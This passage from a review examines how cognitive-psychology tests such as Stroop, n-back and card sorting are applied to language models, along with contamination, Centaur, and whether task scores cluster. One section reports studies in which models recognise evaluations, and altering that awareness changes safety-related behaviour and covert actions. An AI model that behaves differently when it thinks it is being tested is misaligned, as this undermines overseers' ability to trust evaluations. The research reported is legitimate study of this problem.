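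In the actual experiment, all three models gave valid answers at least 98% of the time, so refusals can't explain the results. On the career items, Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 points less accurate when the pairs were incongruent, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.7 points less accurate, and GPT-5 showed no detectable difference.

However, a valid answer doesn't show that the model understood the task. Qwen 1.5 14B, for example, wrote well-formed sentences about the wrong letters. An n-back study would also need to check which task the valid answers fit.

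### Making misunderstanding a testable explanation

If researchers can blame any failure on misunderstanding, no result could ever show that a model lacks an ability. A defender can always suggest that a better prompt would have worked. The explanation is useful only if it predicts something that the alternatives don't. For a 2-back test, the main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | False "match" answers | Timing of errors | What should help |
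|---|---|---|---|
| The model does 1-back | When a letter repeats the previous one | Throughout | Clearer instructions or examples |
| The model drifts to 1-back | When a letter repeats the previous one | Mostly later | Showing correct earlier answers |
| Nearby letters interfere | When a letter repeats one near the target | Throughout | Sequences with fewer lures |
| The model says "match" too readily | For any letter | Throughout | Adjusting the threshold |

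Hu and Lewis's explanation for the weakest models passes the first part of this test, because it predicts which wrong letter the model will name. The last column supports it less clearly. Qwen 1.5 14B did not learn 2-back even with instructions, a worked example and repeated corrections. Hu and Lewis take this as further evidence of misunderstanding, but a model that was unable to do 2-back would also have failed, so after that much help the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The results show that these methods failed to get the model to do 2-back, but not how many letters it could have kept track of if they had succeeded.

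## Why do card-sorting studies reach opposite conclusions?

Language models sorted cards far worse than people in one study, but about as well or better in three others. The best-supported explanation is that only some of the studies let models write out their reasoning before choosing a card. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested the same three models with and without this step. With cards described in text, the models got about 38% right when they answered directly and about 85% when they reasoned first. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because it barely helped the small models in the study with the low scores.

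### A study in which models fail

The low scores come from de Langis and colleagues, who tested six open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model sorted 102 cards described in text. Every card matched one of the four options by colour, another by shape and a third by number. Each sorting rule applied twice, for 10 to 15 cards in a row each time.

Given instructions adapted from those for people, five of the six models sorted 30% to 32% of the cards correctly, and Gemma 2 9B sorted 12% correctly. People usually get 70% to 80% right. A player who ignored the feedback and always sorted by colour would get about a third right, so the models showed little sign of using the feedback. Their accuracy did not improve as they saw more cards under the same rule, and it fell over the conversation. Two other models, which sorted pictures of the cards, did little better, at 34% and 41%.

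De Langis and colleagues then told the models to keep the same rule after "correct", try a different one after "incorrect", and ignore all but the last one or two messages. A program that followed this advice literally would make about two errors per rule, one when the rule changed and on average one more while guessing the new rule, and would score 80% to 87%. With the advice, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 31% to 50% and Qwen2 72B from 32% to 48%, but Llama 3.1 8B fell slightly. Putting the same information under headings raised Qwen2 72B's score to 52% but halved Gemma 2 27B's to 20%.

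These models can't have failed merely because they didn't think of a strategy. But the strategy was harder to carry out than it sounds, because the version with advice asked for only an option number. To keep the same rule, a model had to look back at the previous card, work out which rule its last choice had followed and apply that rule to the new card, all before it wrote anything. The basic version and the version with headings had the model write the name of its rule beside the number, but that didn't reliably raise accuracy.

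Some of the instructions may also be flawed. In three versions of a prompt in the appendix, the example of sorting by number pairs two yellow triangles with four green triangles and marks the answer correct, although the cards match by shape. Other prompts in the appendix have correct examples, but any model given a faulty one had to learn the task from an example that contradicted the rule.

Models trained to reason did not close the gap. A reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 14% to 30%, depending on the instructions, and the ordinary version scored 28% to 33%. Qwen3 8B reached 53% with the advice but 22% with the headings. The models often generated 30,000 tokens of reasoning without reaching an answer, or described cards that didn't exist. Qwen3 8B once wrote that its last answer was correct and then that the rule might have changed, although it had been instructed to keep a rule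 that worked.

Reasoning helped far more on the flanker task than on card sorting, bringing accuracy on incongruent items to about the human level of 95%. A flanker item is a single question that contains all the information needed to answer it. In card sorting, the right answer depends on a growing record of cards, choices and feedback, so a model has many more chances to lose track or make something up.

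### Three studies in which models succeed

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 64 cards, shown as text and as images. The rule changed after ten correct answers in a row, and the main score was the number of such runs. With text cards, the models averaged 0.3 to 0.5 runs when they answered directly and 4.6 to 5.0 when they reasoned first. Thirty people averaged 4.7.

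Counting runs exaggerates the difference between the conditions, because one slip resets the count. Claude sorted 57% of the image cards correctly without reasoning but completed only 0.1 runs on average. The errors that Hao and colleagues report can be converted into the percentage of cards each model got right:

| | Text, direct | Text, reasoning | Images, direct | Images, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
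| GPT-4o | 37% | 85% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 84% | 35% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% | 87% | 57% | 85% |

People got 85% right. On text cards without reasoning, these commercial models did no better than the larger open models given the advice. The two studies therefore agree quite well where their conditions are most alike, even though one concludes that models lack flexibility and the other that they have it at a human level.

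The scores also depended on one sentence in the instructions, which said that the rule would never combine two features, such as colour and number. Without that sentence, the average number of runs fell from 4.8 to 2.6 for Gemini, from 4.6 to 3.5 for GPT-4o and from 5.0 to 4.7 for Claude, although all three were reasoning. A model that considers "red and two" as a possible rule is solving a harder problem than the researchers intended, rather than being inflexible.

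*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented the task as matching items to treasure chests. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than 120 students, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. The instructions named the three possible rules and said that an error meant it was time to adjust. To improve performance, Li and colleagues also had every model give a reason for each choice. The next prompt then listed all the model's earlier choices, reasons and results.

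*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tests the newest models with NeuroCognition, a benchmark built from three clinical tests. In its card-sorting test, the rule changes after five correct answers in a row. A completed rule earns 5 divided by the number of cards the player needed, an unfinished rule earns 0, and the score is the average over all the rules. Players aren't told when the rule changes, so even an excellent player usually makes an error after each change, and one error per rule gives a score of 5/6, or 0.83.

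On the easier text version, eight of the ten models scored between 0.76 and 0.85, close to the best possible score, and eleven people averaged 0.82. On the image version, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 still scored at least 0.80, while the other six fell to between 0.11 and 0.42. People scored 0.79. Images are therefore a serious obstacle for most of these models but not for the strongest ones, at least in card sorting.

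Whether the best model beats people depends on whether the people have to remember earlier cards. On the easier text version, GPT-5 scored 0.85. People who had to remember earlier cards averaged 0.82, and people who could see the whole record, as the models could, averaged 0.86. With eleven participants and scores so close to the ceiling, neither difference means much.

### Which differences could explain the conflict?

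| | de Langis and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Haznitrama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six open models, plus two for images and some reasoning models | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 | Ten, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Format | Mostly text | Text and images | Text | Text and images |
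| Instructions | Human-style, or with a strategy | Name the rules and exclude combinations | Name the rules and say to adjust after errors | Name the features and say to keep a rule until an error |
| History supplied | The conversation so far | The conversation so far | All past choices, reasons and results | All past choices and feedback |
| Reasoning | Not in the main test | With and without | Always | Always |
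| Rule changes after | 10–15 cards, right or wrong | 10 correct in a row | 8 correct in a row | 5 correct in a row |
| Score | Share correct | Runs of ten | Number correct | Speed in completing each rule |
| Human baseline | Published norms | 30 people | 120 people | 11 people |

The strongest evidence is for reasoning, because Hao and colleagues varied reasoning while keeping the models and the task the same. The evidence for instructions is also good, since one sentence caused Gemini to fail almost half its runs, and strategic advice raised Llama 3.1 70B's score by 19 percentage points.

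Results also depend on which model is tested. On the easier text version of NeuroCognition, where every model could reason and see its history, scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.85. Qwen3-VL scored lowest despite having 235 billion parameters, so size and reasoning together don't guarantee success. Kennedy and Nowak, in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, also found that some models could switch between tasks, while others could do each task in a separate conversation but failed to switch within one.

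The human baselines differ too little to explain the conflict. People got 77% right in the norms that de Langis and colleagues used and 85% in Hao and colleagues' experiment, a gap of 8 points, whereas reasoning changed the models' scores on text cards by more than 45 points.

The timing of rule changes may have had a larger effect. De Langis and colleagues changed the rule every 10 to 15 cards, whether or not the model had found it, while the other three studies changed it only after a run of correct answers. A model that learned slowly could therefore spend all 64 cards in Hao and colleagues' experiment on one rule. Nobody has tested the same model under both schedules.

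The studies also don't separate the effect of reasoning from the strength of the model. De Langis and colleagues tested reasoning on cards only in models with about 8 billion parameters, not in Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen2 72B, and no study gave GPT-4o or Claude the 102-card version. The studies therefore don't show whether the larger open models would have reached a human score with reasoning, or whether the commercial models would have struggled with the longer task. Testing both groups of models on both versions, with and without reasoning, would answer this. None of the four studies gave the models tools, but *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) did.

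### What the errors add

A total score doesn't show whether a player clings to an old rule, never finds the new one, or finds it and then loses it. Researchers usually measure clinging by counting perseverative errors. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, these errors made up 2% to 9% of the models' answers with the basic instructions, compared with 12% of people's. The models made fewer of them because they had rarely learned a rule to cling to, not because they were more flexible than people.

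De Langis and colleagues add that a person who scored as low as these models might have a clinical impairment. The comparison is loose. The test became a clinical tool largely because patients with frontal-lobe damage kept sorting by the old rule, which these models seldom did.

Li and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Their models, except DeepSeek-R1, made more perseverative errors than other errors, while the students made fewer. They take this as a sign that models learn in a non-human way, but people can show the same pattern. Those in the study by Hao and colleagues averaged 6.9 perseverative errors and 2.8 others. Even a perfect player would make about twice as many perseverative errors as other errors, because each unannounced rule change causes one, and the player then has two rules left to try and picks the wrong one about half the time.

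Li and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the choices. It gives each rule a weight and updates the weights after every card:

new weight = (1 − *r*) × old weight + *r* × signal

The signal gives more weight to rules that fit the latest feedback. If *r* is 1, any rule that the feedback contradicts loses all its weight at once. After correct answers, *r* averaged 0.997 in people and just under 1.000 in every language model except DeepSeek-R1. This difference is statistically significant but negligible in practice. It looks enormous by the usual measure of effect size only because the estimates hardly vary within each group. After errors, *r* differed somewhat more, at 0.92 in people and 0.95 to 1.00 in the models. The models seem to respond to feedback more consistently than the students, but this is weak evidence that they learn in a fundamentally different way.

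Haznitrama and colleagues use two error rates that avoid penalising unavoidable errors:

- The perseverative response rate covers the cards on which feedback has already ruled out at least one rule since the last change. It is the share of these cards on which the player uses a rule that has been ruled out.
- Failure to maintain set covers the cards that follow three correct answers in a row under the current rule. It is the share of these cards that the player gets wrong.

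A perfect player scores 0 on both. Other studies define losing a rule differently. Hao and colleagues require five correct answers first. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which tests a model called Centaur against data from 375 students, counts a switch after any correct answer.

These rates can separate models with similar scores. On the easier image version, o4-mini scored 0.35 and mainly had trouble staying on a rule. After finding one, it got 32% of the remaining cards wrong, but it used a rule already shown to be wrong on only 9% of the relevant cards. GLM 4.5V scored 0.31 on the harder text version, which adds background colour as a fourth possible rule, and had trouble abandoning wrong rules. It never lost a rule it had found, but it used one already shown to be wrong 68% of the time. Each model's results come from only three runs.

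Even so, a model that gives a wrong answer after a run of correct ones may have misread the card rather than dropped the rule. On the easier text version, o4-mini got only 2% of cards wrong after finding a rule, so the images evidently caused most of its errors.

Haznitrama and colleagues distinguish grounding failures, which are failures of basic skills such as reading the material or following the answer format, from cognitive failures, which are failures of the ability the test targets. Their card-sorting error rates don't separate the two.

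Hao and colleagues asked the models to describe the cards, and the results suggest how much grounding can matter. Claude made no mistakes in its descriptions, and its sorting accuracy with reasoning was almost the same for images as for text. GPT-4o named every colour and shape correctly but miscounted the shapes on about 3% of cards. Each image showed five cards, so about one image in six contained a miscounted card if the mistakes were independent. GPT-4o's sorting accuracy was 14 points lower on images than on text. Losing track of the rule may also contribute, because notes listing recent rules and feedback helped the NeuroCognition models somewhat on the harder image version, though the gain narrowly missed statistical significance.

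Hao and colleagues also told models to act as if their goal maintenance, inhibition or updating were impaired. Claude's average fell from 5.0 runs to between 1.5 and 3.6, and the researchers suggest that such patterns may be evidence of a brain-like architecture for switching. But a model could imitate impairment without having that architecture, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have been reproducing stereotypes of patients.

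### Remembering the boxes and reading the grid

NeuroCognition's test of spatial working memory shows more clearly how people and models can fail at different parts of one task. The player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. Once found, the token moves to a box that has never held it, and the search continues until every box has held it. The easier version has 8 boxes and one kind of token, and the harder one has 12 boxes and two kinds. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by 1 minus the ratio of avoidable errors to valid guesses. There are three kinds of avoidable error:

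- opening a box that has already yielded all its tokens
- reopening a box known to be empty before any token has moved
- naming a box that doesn't exist

People averaged 0.90 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see them. All the participants who explained their errors blamed forgetting. The models always had the full record, yet on the harder image version GPT-5 scored 0.63, and seven of the ten models scored below 0.15. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble maintaining information and models have trouble manipulating it, by which they mean selecting and updating it and using it to pursue a goal.

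The conclusion about people is well supported, because a visible record removed most of their errors. The conclusion about models is less well supported, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can evidently manipulate the information once they can read it. Neither model made avoidable errors on the harder text version, which requires the same updating, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the images.

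Haznitrama and colleagues classify reopening an empty box as a cognitive failure and naming a nonexistent box as a grounding failure, but a model that misreads the grid could easily do both. Poor manipulation is a better explanation for Qwen3-VL's result on the harder text version, which has no image to misread. There the model reopened boxes about 19 times per run after they had yielded all their tokens.

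## Could a model pass, or fail, because it has read about the test?

The strongest models now sort cards about as well as people, but psychologists have been publishing work on the card-sorting test since 1948. Training data drawn from large parts of the internet very probably includes descriptions of it and of the Stroop, flanker and n-back tasks. Contamination means that a test's items, procedure or known results appear in the training data.

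A model that has seen the exact items could repeat the answers. One that has read about the procedure may already know something participants are supposed to work out, such as that the sorting rule changes without warning. In both cases the score would overstate the model's ability. Exposure to published results could instead make the score too low. Many texts report that people stumble when asked to name the ink colour of the word RED printed in green, and a model that imitated those people would make the same mistake even if it could name the colour.

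No published study seems to have tested directly whether language models have memorised executive-function tasks. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their models' training data may include published test materials and that they did not test for this contamination. De Langis and colleagues don't mention contamination among their limitations. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from other kinds of psychological test.

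### Have models memorised psychological tests?

The closest thing to a direct check is a study of questionnaires. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether 21 models could recall items from four questionnaires about personality, values and morality. They gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item's number and asked for the item's text. The answers scored an average of 0.31 for similarity to the real items, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. A short definition of the trait that the item measures scores 0.32, so on average the models did no better than someone who knew only which trait the item measured.

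GPT-5 was an exception, at 0.56. When the researchers removed the key word from each item, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", GPT-5 restored it 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39%. It has probably memorised many of the items.

Models also matched items to the traits they measure, with an average F1 score (which penalises both missed and false matches) of 0.94 out of 1. When asked to answer so that the test gave a particular score, GPT-5 missed by 0.1 points on average. Han and colleagues count both results as contamination, but these results are weaker evidence than the recall of item text, because anyone who understands English can tell that an item about being reserved concerns extraversion, and which answer an extravert would give. The study didn't test whether familiarity changes the answers models give when nobody asks for a particular score.

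Memorised answers are unlikely to explain a pass on most executive-function tasks, because a program can generate new items. For example, there are about 10²⁶ possible n-back sequences of 24 letters drawn from 20, with 8 matches at 2-back. Hou and colleagues reused public trial sequences for the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks, but a model would gain little from having seen them, since each item contains everything needed to answer it. Memorisation is a greater risk when the wording is fixed. Three of the 13 tasks in *CogBattery* reuse written questions from the human studies, but none of the three tests executive function.

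If a test does have fixed items, a model may have seen them even if a web search doesn't find them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) studied a large exam of academic knowledge and found that, in science and technical subjects, the models' behaviour suggested about 38 percentage points more memorisation than a web search did. Developers can search the training data for long runs of matching words, but as *WinoWhat* (2025) points out, that requires access to the data and can miss rephrased copies.

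### Knowing the test and doing it

Familiarity with the procedure should matter more in card sorting than in the Stroop task. Stroop instructions state the whole procedure, so reading about the task beforehand adds little. In card sorting, the player has to discover the rule and notice when it changes, but someone who has read about the test already knows which rules to try.

Yet the models in the study by de Langis and colleagues didn't seem to make full use of anything they had read about the test. Advice on strategy clearly helped the two largest models, and it would hardly have helped if they had already been applying the same strategy from memory.

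On 10 January 2025, Patel and colleagues, who ran the Stroop experiment with long word lists, sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten mismatched colour words without any instructions. According to PNAS Nexus, Claude identified the Stroop test and paired the words with colours, but got only seven of the ten colours right. A model can therefore recognise the test and still get items wrong, so we can't assume that contamination will inflate Stroop scores, or that a low score means the test was new to the model.

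The conversation is weak evidence about executive control. Even if the ten answers were independent, a score of seven would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Claude's average on lists of 20 words with instructions was only slightly higher, so it isn't clear that it did worse than usual. Nobody had told it to ignore the words, so it can't have forgotten an instruction to do so. It may also have misjudged some colours, which a matching list of X strings would have helped to check. The wording of the question mattered so much in the experiments by Teker and colleagues that a trial with no question is especially hard to interpret.

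### A familiar test with a small change

Reading about a test can also make a model fail if the researcher changes the test and the model answers the old version. The best-known examples come from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In a typical false-belief story, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the test-taker has to say where the owner will look for it.

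Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved specially written stories of this kind as well as a six-year-old. Tomer Ullman (2023) showed that models that did well on such tests failed when he changed the stories slightly. Lin describes a later, more extreme case from Shapira and colleagues, in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was placed *on* a box instead of *in* it. An object on a box is in plain view, which can change what a character knows. A score of zero suggests that GPT-4 consistently gave the answer to the familiar story.

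This is good evidence that GPT-4's success on the original story didn't depend on tracking what the character could see. It is weaker evidence that the model had memorised that story, because it could instead have learned the general pattern from many similar ones. Other studies that Lin cites found failures after translation or when beliefs had to be updated during the story.

A lower score on an altered test doesn't always mean that the model had memorised the original, either. In the letter puzzles that Webb and colleagues gave to GPT-4, for example, shuffling the alphabet mainly made it harder to count positions, which has little to do with analogy.

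The same caution applies to card sorting. When Haznitrama and colleagues added background colour as a fourth rule, weaker models kept using wrong rules and stopped using correct ones more often on the image version. But people's scores fell too, from 0.79 to 0.74, so some of the models' drop comes from having more rules to consider. On the text version, the best models still matched people with the fourth rule added, so they can't have been merely repeating a routine for colour, shape and number. However, the prompt did tell them which features could matter.

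### Could a model be copying people's mistakes?

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that large replication projects found GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments. The effects were often larger than in people, and some appeared where the original study had found none. A model might produce these results if it had learned what psychology papers usually report.

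It could also have learned how people behave from their other writing. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a study in which a model's predictions of 476 experimental effects correlated at 0.85 with the real results, and remained accurate for studies that weren't public when it was trained. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, predicted the conclusions of papers from 2024 better than those of earlier papers. Some of the 2024 papers may have circulated as drafts before that cutoff. Still, models can apparently predict results they haven't read, so a human-like effect doesn't prove that a model has read about it.

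On executive-function tasks, the models' errors don't look copied. Texts on memory often say that people can repeat about seven digits, yet the models that de Langis and colleagues studied could repeat far longer lists. They also made fewer perseverative errors than people do, although the card-sorting test is known for these errors. The models' large Stroop effect is more ambiguous, because a model that knew only the direction of the human effect might well exaggerate it. However, CLIP, which only matches images to captions, also shows a large effect, so imitation isn't needed to produce one.

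### Centaur, a model trained on human results

Centaur was deliberately exposed to psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues made it by further training a Llama model on the choices people made in them. According to Pirolli's *Not Even Wrong* (2025), the data consisted of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice well, and its developers proposed using it to try out experiments before running them on people.

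In August 2025, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* tested whether Centaur would also behave like a person when it made all the choices itself. Good predictions don't guarantee this. If people seldom switch choices, the rule "same choice as last time" will usually predict them correctly, but a program that followed the rule would never switch.

One test was a reversal task of a type that Centaur had trained on. Two options paid out 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur switched only weakly to the better option, and in some runs it never switched. The Llama model without the extra training came closer to the expected pattern, though that pattern came from a simulated learner, not from people. In another task from the training set, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur didn't show this effect.

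Centaur's training set did not include card sorting, so the task tested whether training on other experiments would carry over. It didn't carry over well, as Centaur was less accurate than students who had done the same task, and it more often kept to wrong rules and abandoned correct ones. This may be partly because Centaur had to name a card immediately, since other models also sort badly when they can't reason first.

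Some evidence points the other way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur's developers let it run freely on a task that separates planning from repeating rewarded choices, and the mix of strategies across its runs resembled the mix across people. But critics quoted in Science (2025) objected that Centaur recalls too many digits and gives superhuman reaction times.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether it uses the instructions at all. They chose the four tasks on which it predicts people best and changed its input in three ways:

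- With the instructions removed, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than models that psychologists had built for each task.
- With only the participants' earlier choices left, it beat those models on two of the four tasks.
- With a false instruction to answer "J" every time, it again beat them on all four.

Some of this is legitimate, since a person's earlier choices do help to predict the next one. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so Liu and Ding go too far in concluding that it bypasses them. The false instruction is the most revealing condition, because Centaur was so practised at predicting people's choices that it kept doing so when told to do something else, much as the habit of reading interferes with naming ink colours in the Stroop task. Training on human data can therefore make a model better at predicting participants while leaving it poor at following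 a new instruction.

### Does a model behave differently when it recognises a test?

Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to recognise that a conversation is an evaluation rather than ordinary use. This is different from recognising a particular test, such as the Stroop test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. In every model, the classifier separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

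It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers altered models' internal awareness of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions across models. In another experiment, adding or removing written remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' written remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. These results are compatible if models can act on their awareness without mentioning it, or mention it without acting on it.

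Almost all of this work concerns safety. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it can tell that a simulated action has no consequences. Neither possibility has an obvious counterpart in the Stroop task. A model might try harder on a test, but that should help with congruent and incongruent items alike, so comparing the two partly controls for this effect.

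It offers less protection if a model guesses the hypothesis. Psychologists usually don't tell participants an experiment's exact purpose, because people who know it may behave as they think the researcher expects. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) warns that models may infer the purpose and adapt their answers. Any model that can name the Stroop test probably knows which items are supposed to be hard. Nobody seems to have measured whether this knowledge changes its score.

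### Which checks help?

| Check | Memorised items | Familiar procedure | Imitated results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly generated items | Rules them out | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Changed response rules | Exposes old answers | Helps if the old procedure no longer works | Helps if the expected error changes |
| Disguised version | Rules them out | Helps if the model doesn't recognise the task | Helps if the model doesn't recognise the task |
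| Familiar and unfamiliar versions compared | Estimates the advantage | Estimates the advantage | Can reveal it |

Using new items is the easiest check but the least complete, because a model may still know how the test works. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) repeated a study of how people judge rule-breaking, using stories that weren't online until after the models' training data ended. In one new story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy interruptions by unruly pets. A model can't have memorised the answer to that story, but the original study also had a restaurant owner who posted a rule, and asked the same kind of question about it. Similarly, a model that has read about a card-sorting test may know that the rule will change, even if the cards are new. A developer could even train a model on millions of generated Stroop lists, and every list in the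 test would still be new.

Changing a test's response rules makes the usual procedure less useful. In card sorting, for example, "wrong" could mean that the player should keep the current rule, and a model that relied on the usual procedure would make predictable errors. But the change also creates a conflict between an old habit and a new instruction, so a model may fail because of weak inhibition even if it never relied on memory to pass the original test.

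A disguised version of a test keeps the conflict but changes its appearance. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must complete a sentence about a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. "Forest" is the right answer, and "hospital" is the tempting error. In the control condition, a word with little meaning replaces "doctor" and both possible answers stay the same, so any difference between the conditions comes from the familiar word. The version closest to the Stroop task redefines words as their opposites, so that "small" means "big".

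Li and colleagues in effect disguised the card-sorting test by using treasure chests instead of cards. Most of their models still beat the students, so success doesn't seem to require the familiar cards. But they also told the models the three possible rules, which kept much of the card-sorting procedure intact.

It is hard to prove that disguising a test has kept a model from recognizing it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which used invented rules for language puzzles, says that verifying that a model had not seen them before would be a substantial project in itself. For models whose training data is public, such as OLMo, it suggests searching the data for overlap. Trying out a test can also expose it to a model. Weeks after the paper's pilot, ChatGPT seemed to recall parts of the project, including fragments of at least one rule.

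Comparing a familiar version of a test with an unfamiliar one is the most informative approach, provided that people take both. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on the unfamiliar version, while people's falls from 95% to 85%. The unfamiliar version is evidently harder for everyone, but the model loses 20 points more than people do. Some of that extra loss may come from a difficulty that only models have, such as counting letters, so the researcher also needs items that require the same reading and counting without the conflict. If the model does well on those items but still loses the extra 20 points, familiarity becomes a much better explanation of its original score.

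## Do the tests hang together across models as they do across people?

If the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks all measure inhibition in language models, a model that does well on one of them should tend to do well on the other two. Its scores on memory tasks should predict its scores on these three less well. Without this pattern, calling a Stroop score "inhibition" doesn't help anyone predict how the model will do on other inhibition tests.

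Rey-Mermet and colleagues found that people's scores on different inhibition tasks correlate only weakly, even when the tests are reliable. The question is whether scores correlate even that much across models.

### Thirteen tasks in five groups

Hou and colleagues examined whether test scores correlate across their 54 open-weight models as they do across people. They sorted their 13 tasks into five groups by the ability psychologists use each task to study in people. Digit span, n-back and operation span made up the working-memory group, and the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks made up the cognitive-control group. The other groups covered memory for events, reasoning about other minds, and judging one's own accuracy.

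Each model got one score per task. For the Stroop and flanker tasks, this was accuracy averaged over the conditions, because interference effects are often unreliable. The analysis therefore tests whether models that do well on the Stroop task overall also do well on the flanker task, which isn't quite the same as testing whether models that resist distraction in one also resist it in the other.

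The researchers first used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first combination explained 39% of the variation and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so it mostly separates large models from small ones. When they removed the effect of size from every task, the first combination explained 27%. A weaker second combination contrasted n-back and the flanker task with wagering and word-list recall, which does not match the five groups. It also changed considerably depending on which model families the analysis included.

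They next tested whether the groups help to predict scores. They held out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task from the general dimension of the other 12 tasks. A second version also used the family's scores on the other tasks in the same group. To predict a flanker score, for example, it gave extra weight to the Stroop and go/no-go scores, which should help if these tasks share an ability. Adding the group scores reduced the prediction error by 3.0%, with a 95% interval from a 5.9% increase to a 6.0% reduction.

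Of all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes, 14.6% did at least as well as the psychological grouping. Grouping the tasks by the form of the answer reduced the error by 4.6%, which wasn't a reliable gain either.

No sample of people had done all 13 tasks, but 345 people had done five of them: digit span, n-back, Stroop, flanker and go/no-go. For these five, Hou and colleagues took the average correlation between tasks in the same group and subtracted the average correlation between tasks in different groups. The table gives the result and two of the individual correlations. The human figure in the last row comes from a different sample.

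| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Same-group minus different-group correlations | 0.158 | −0.022 |
| Digit span with n-back (same group) | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Digit span with Stroop (different groups) | 0.06 | 0.44 |

The difference in the first row is 0.18, but its interval runs from −0.10 to 0.37, so it doesn't establish that people and models differ. The other two rows suggest a difference more strongly. In models, digit span correlated much more closely with the Stroop task than with n-back, the opposite of what we'd expect from the groups. Unreliable scores can't explain the weak correlation with n-back, because the models' reliabilities on these five tasks were at least 0.97.

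### What the null result rules out

To check whether their two tests would detect the five groups if models had them, Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores in which the groups were about as distinct as in people. One test detected the groups in 97 sets, where no more than 5% of the random groupings did as well as the real one. The other detected them in only 26, where the interval for the improvement in prediction excluded zero.

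The interval from −5.9% to 6.0% is therefore weak evidence, because it would include zero about three times out of four even if the groups were as distinct in models as in people. The comparison with random groupings is more informative. If the simulations are realistic, groups as distinct as those in people would rarely produce a figure as high as 14.6%, so these tasks probably don't form groups that distinct in these models. However, the researchers added this check after seeing their results, and their estimate of how distinct the groups are in people comes from only five tasks.

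The result doesn't rule out weaker groups. It also doesn't show that models lack the abilities, because the text versions of the tests may measure them badly. Most of the models, for example, were at chance level even on congruent flanker items, so their flanker scores can hardly reflect how well they resist distraction. Scoring each task by its main effect, such as Stroop interference, instead of overall performance didn't reveal the groups either. Adding the groups then made predictions 2.0% worse, again with an interval that included zero.

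### Samples of six and ten models

People with a larger working memory tend to do better on card sorting and other executive tasks. De Langis and colleagues found no such correlation in their six main models, but they don't report the size of the correlation.

With six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in six. De Langis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.76 between average memory span and the number of attention heads (the parallel units in which a transformer computes attention), but it wasn't significant. With six independent cases, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.76 runs from about −0.14 to 0.97.

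The correlation between memory and card sorting in their published scores also depends on the prompt. Across the six models, accuracy at repeating 15 digits backwards correlates with card-sorting accuracy at about 0.32 under the basic instructions and about 0.74 when the instructions include advice on strategy. Neither correlation is reliably different from zero, but 0.74 is little evidence that the two are unrelated. Under the basic instructions, five of the six models sorted between 30% and 32% of cards correctly, so there was very little variation for memory to explain.

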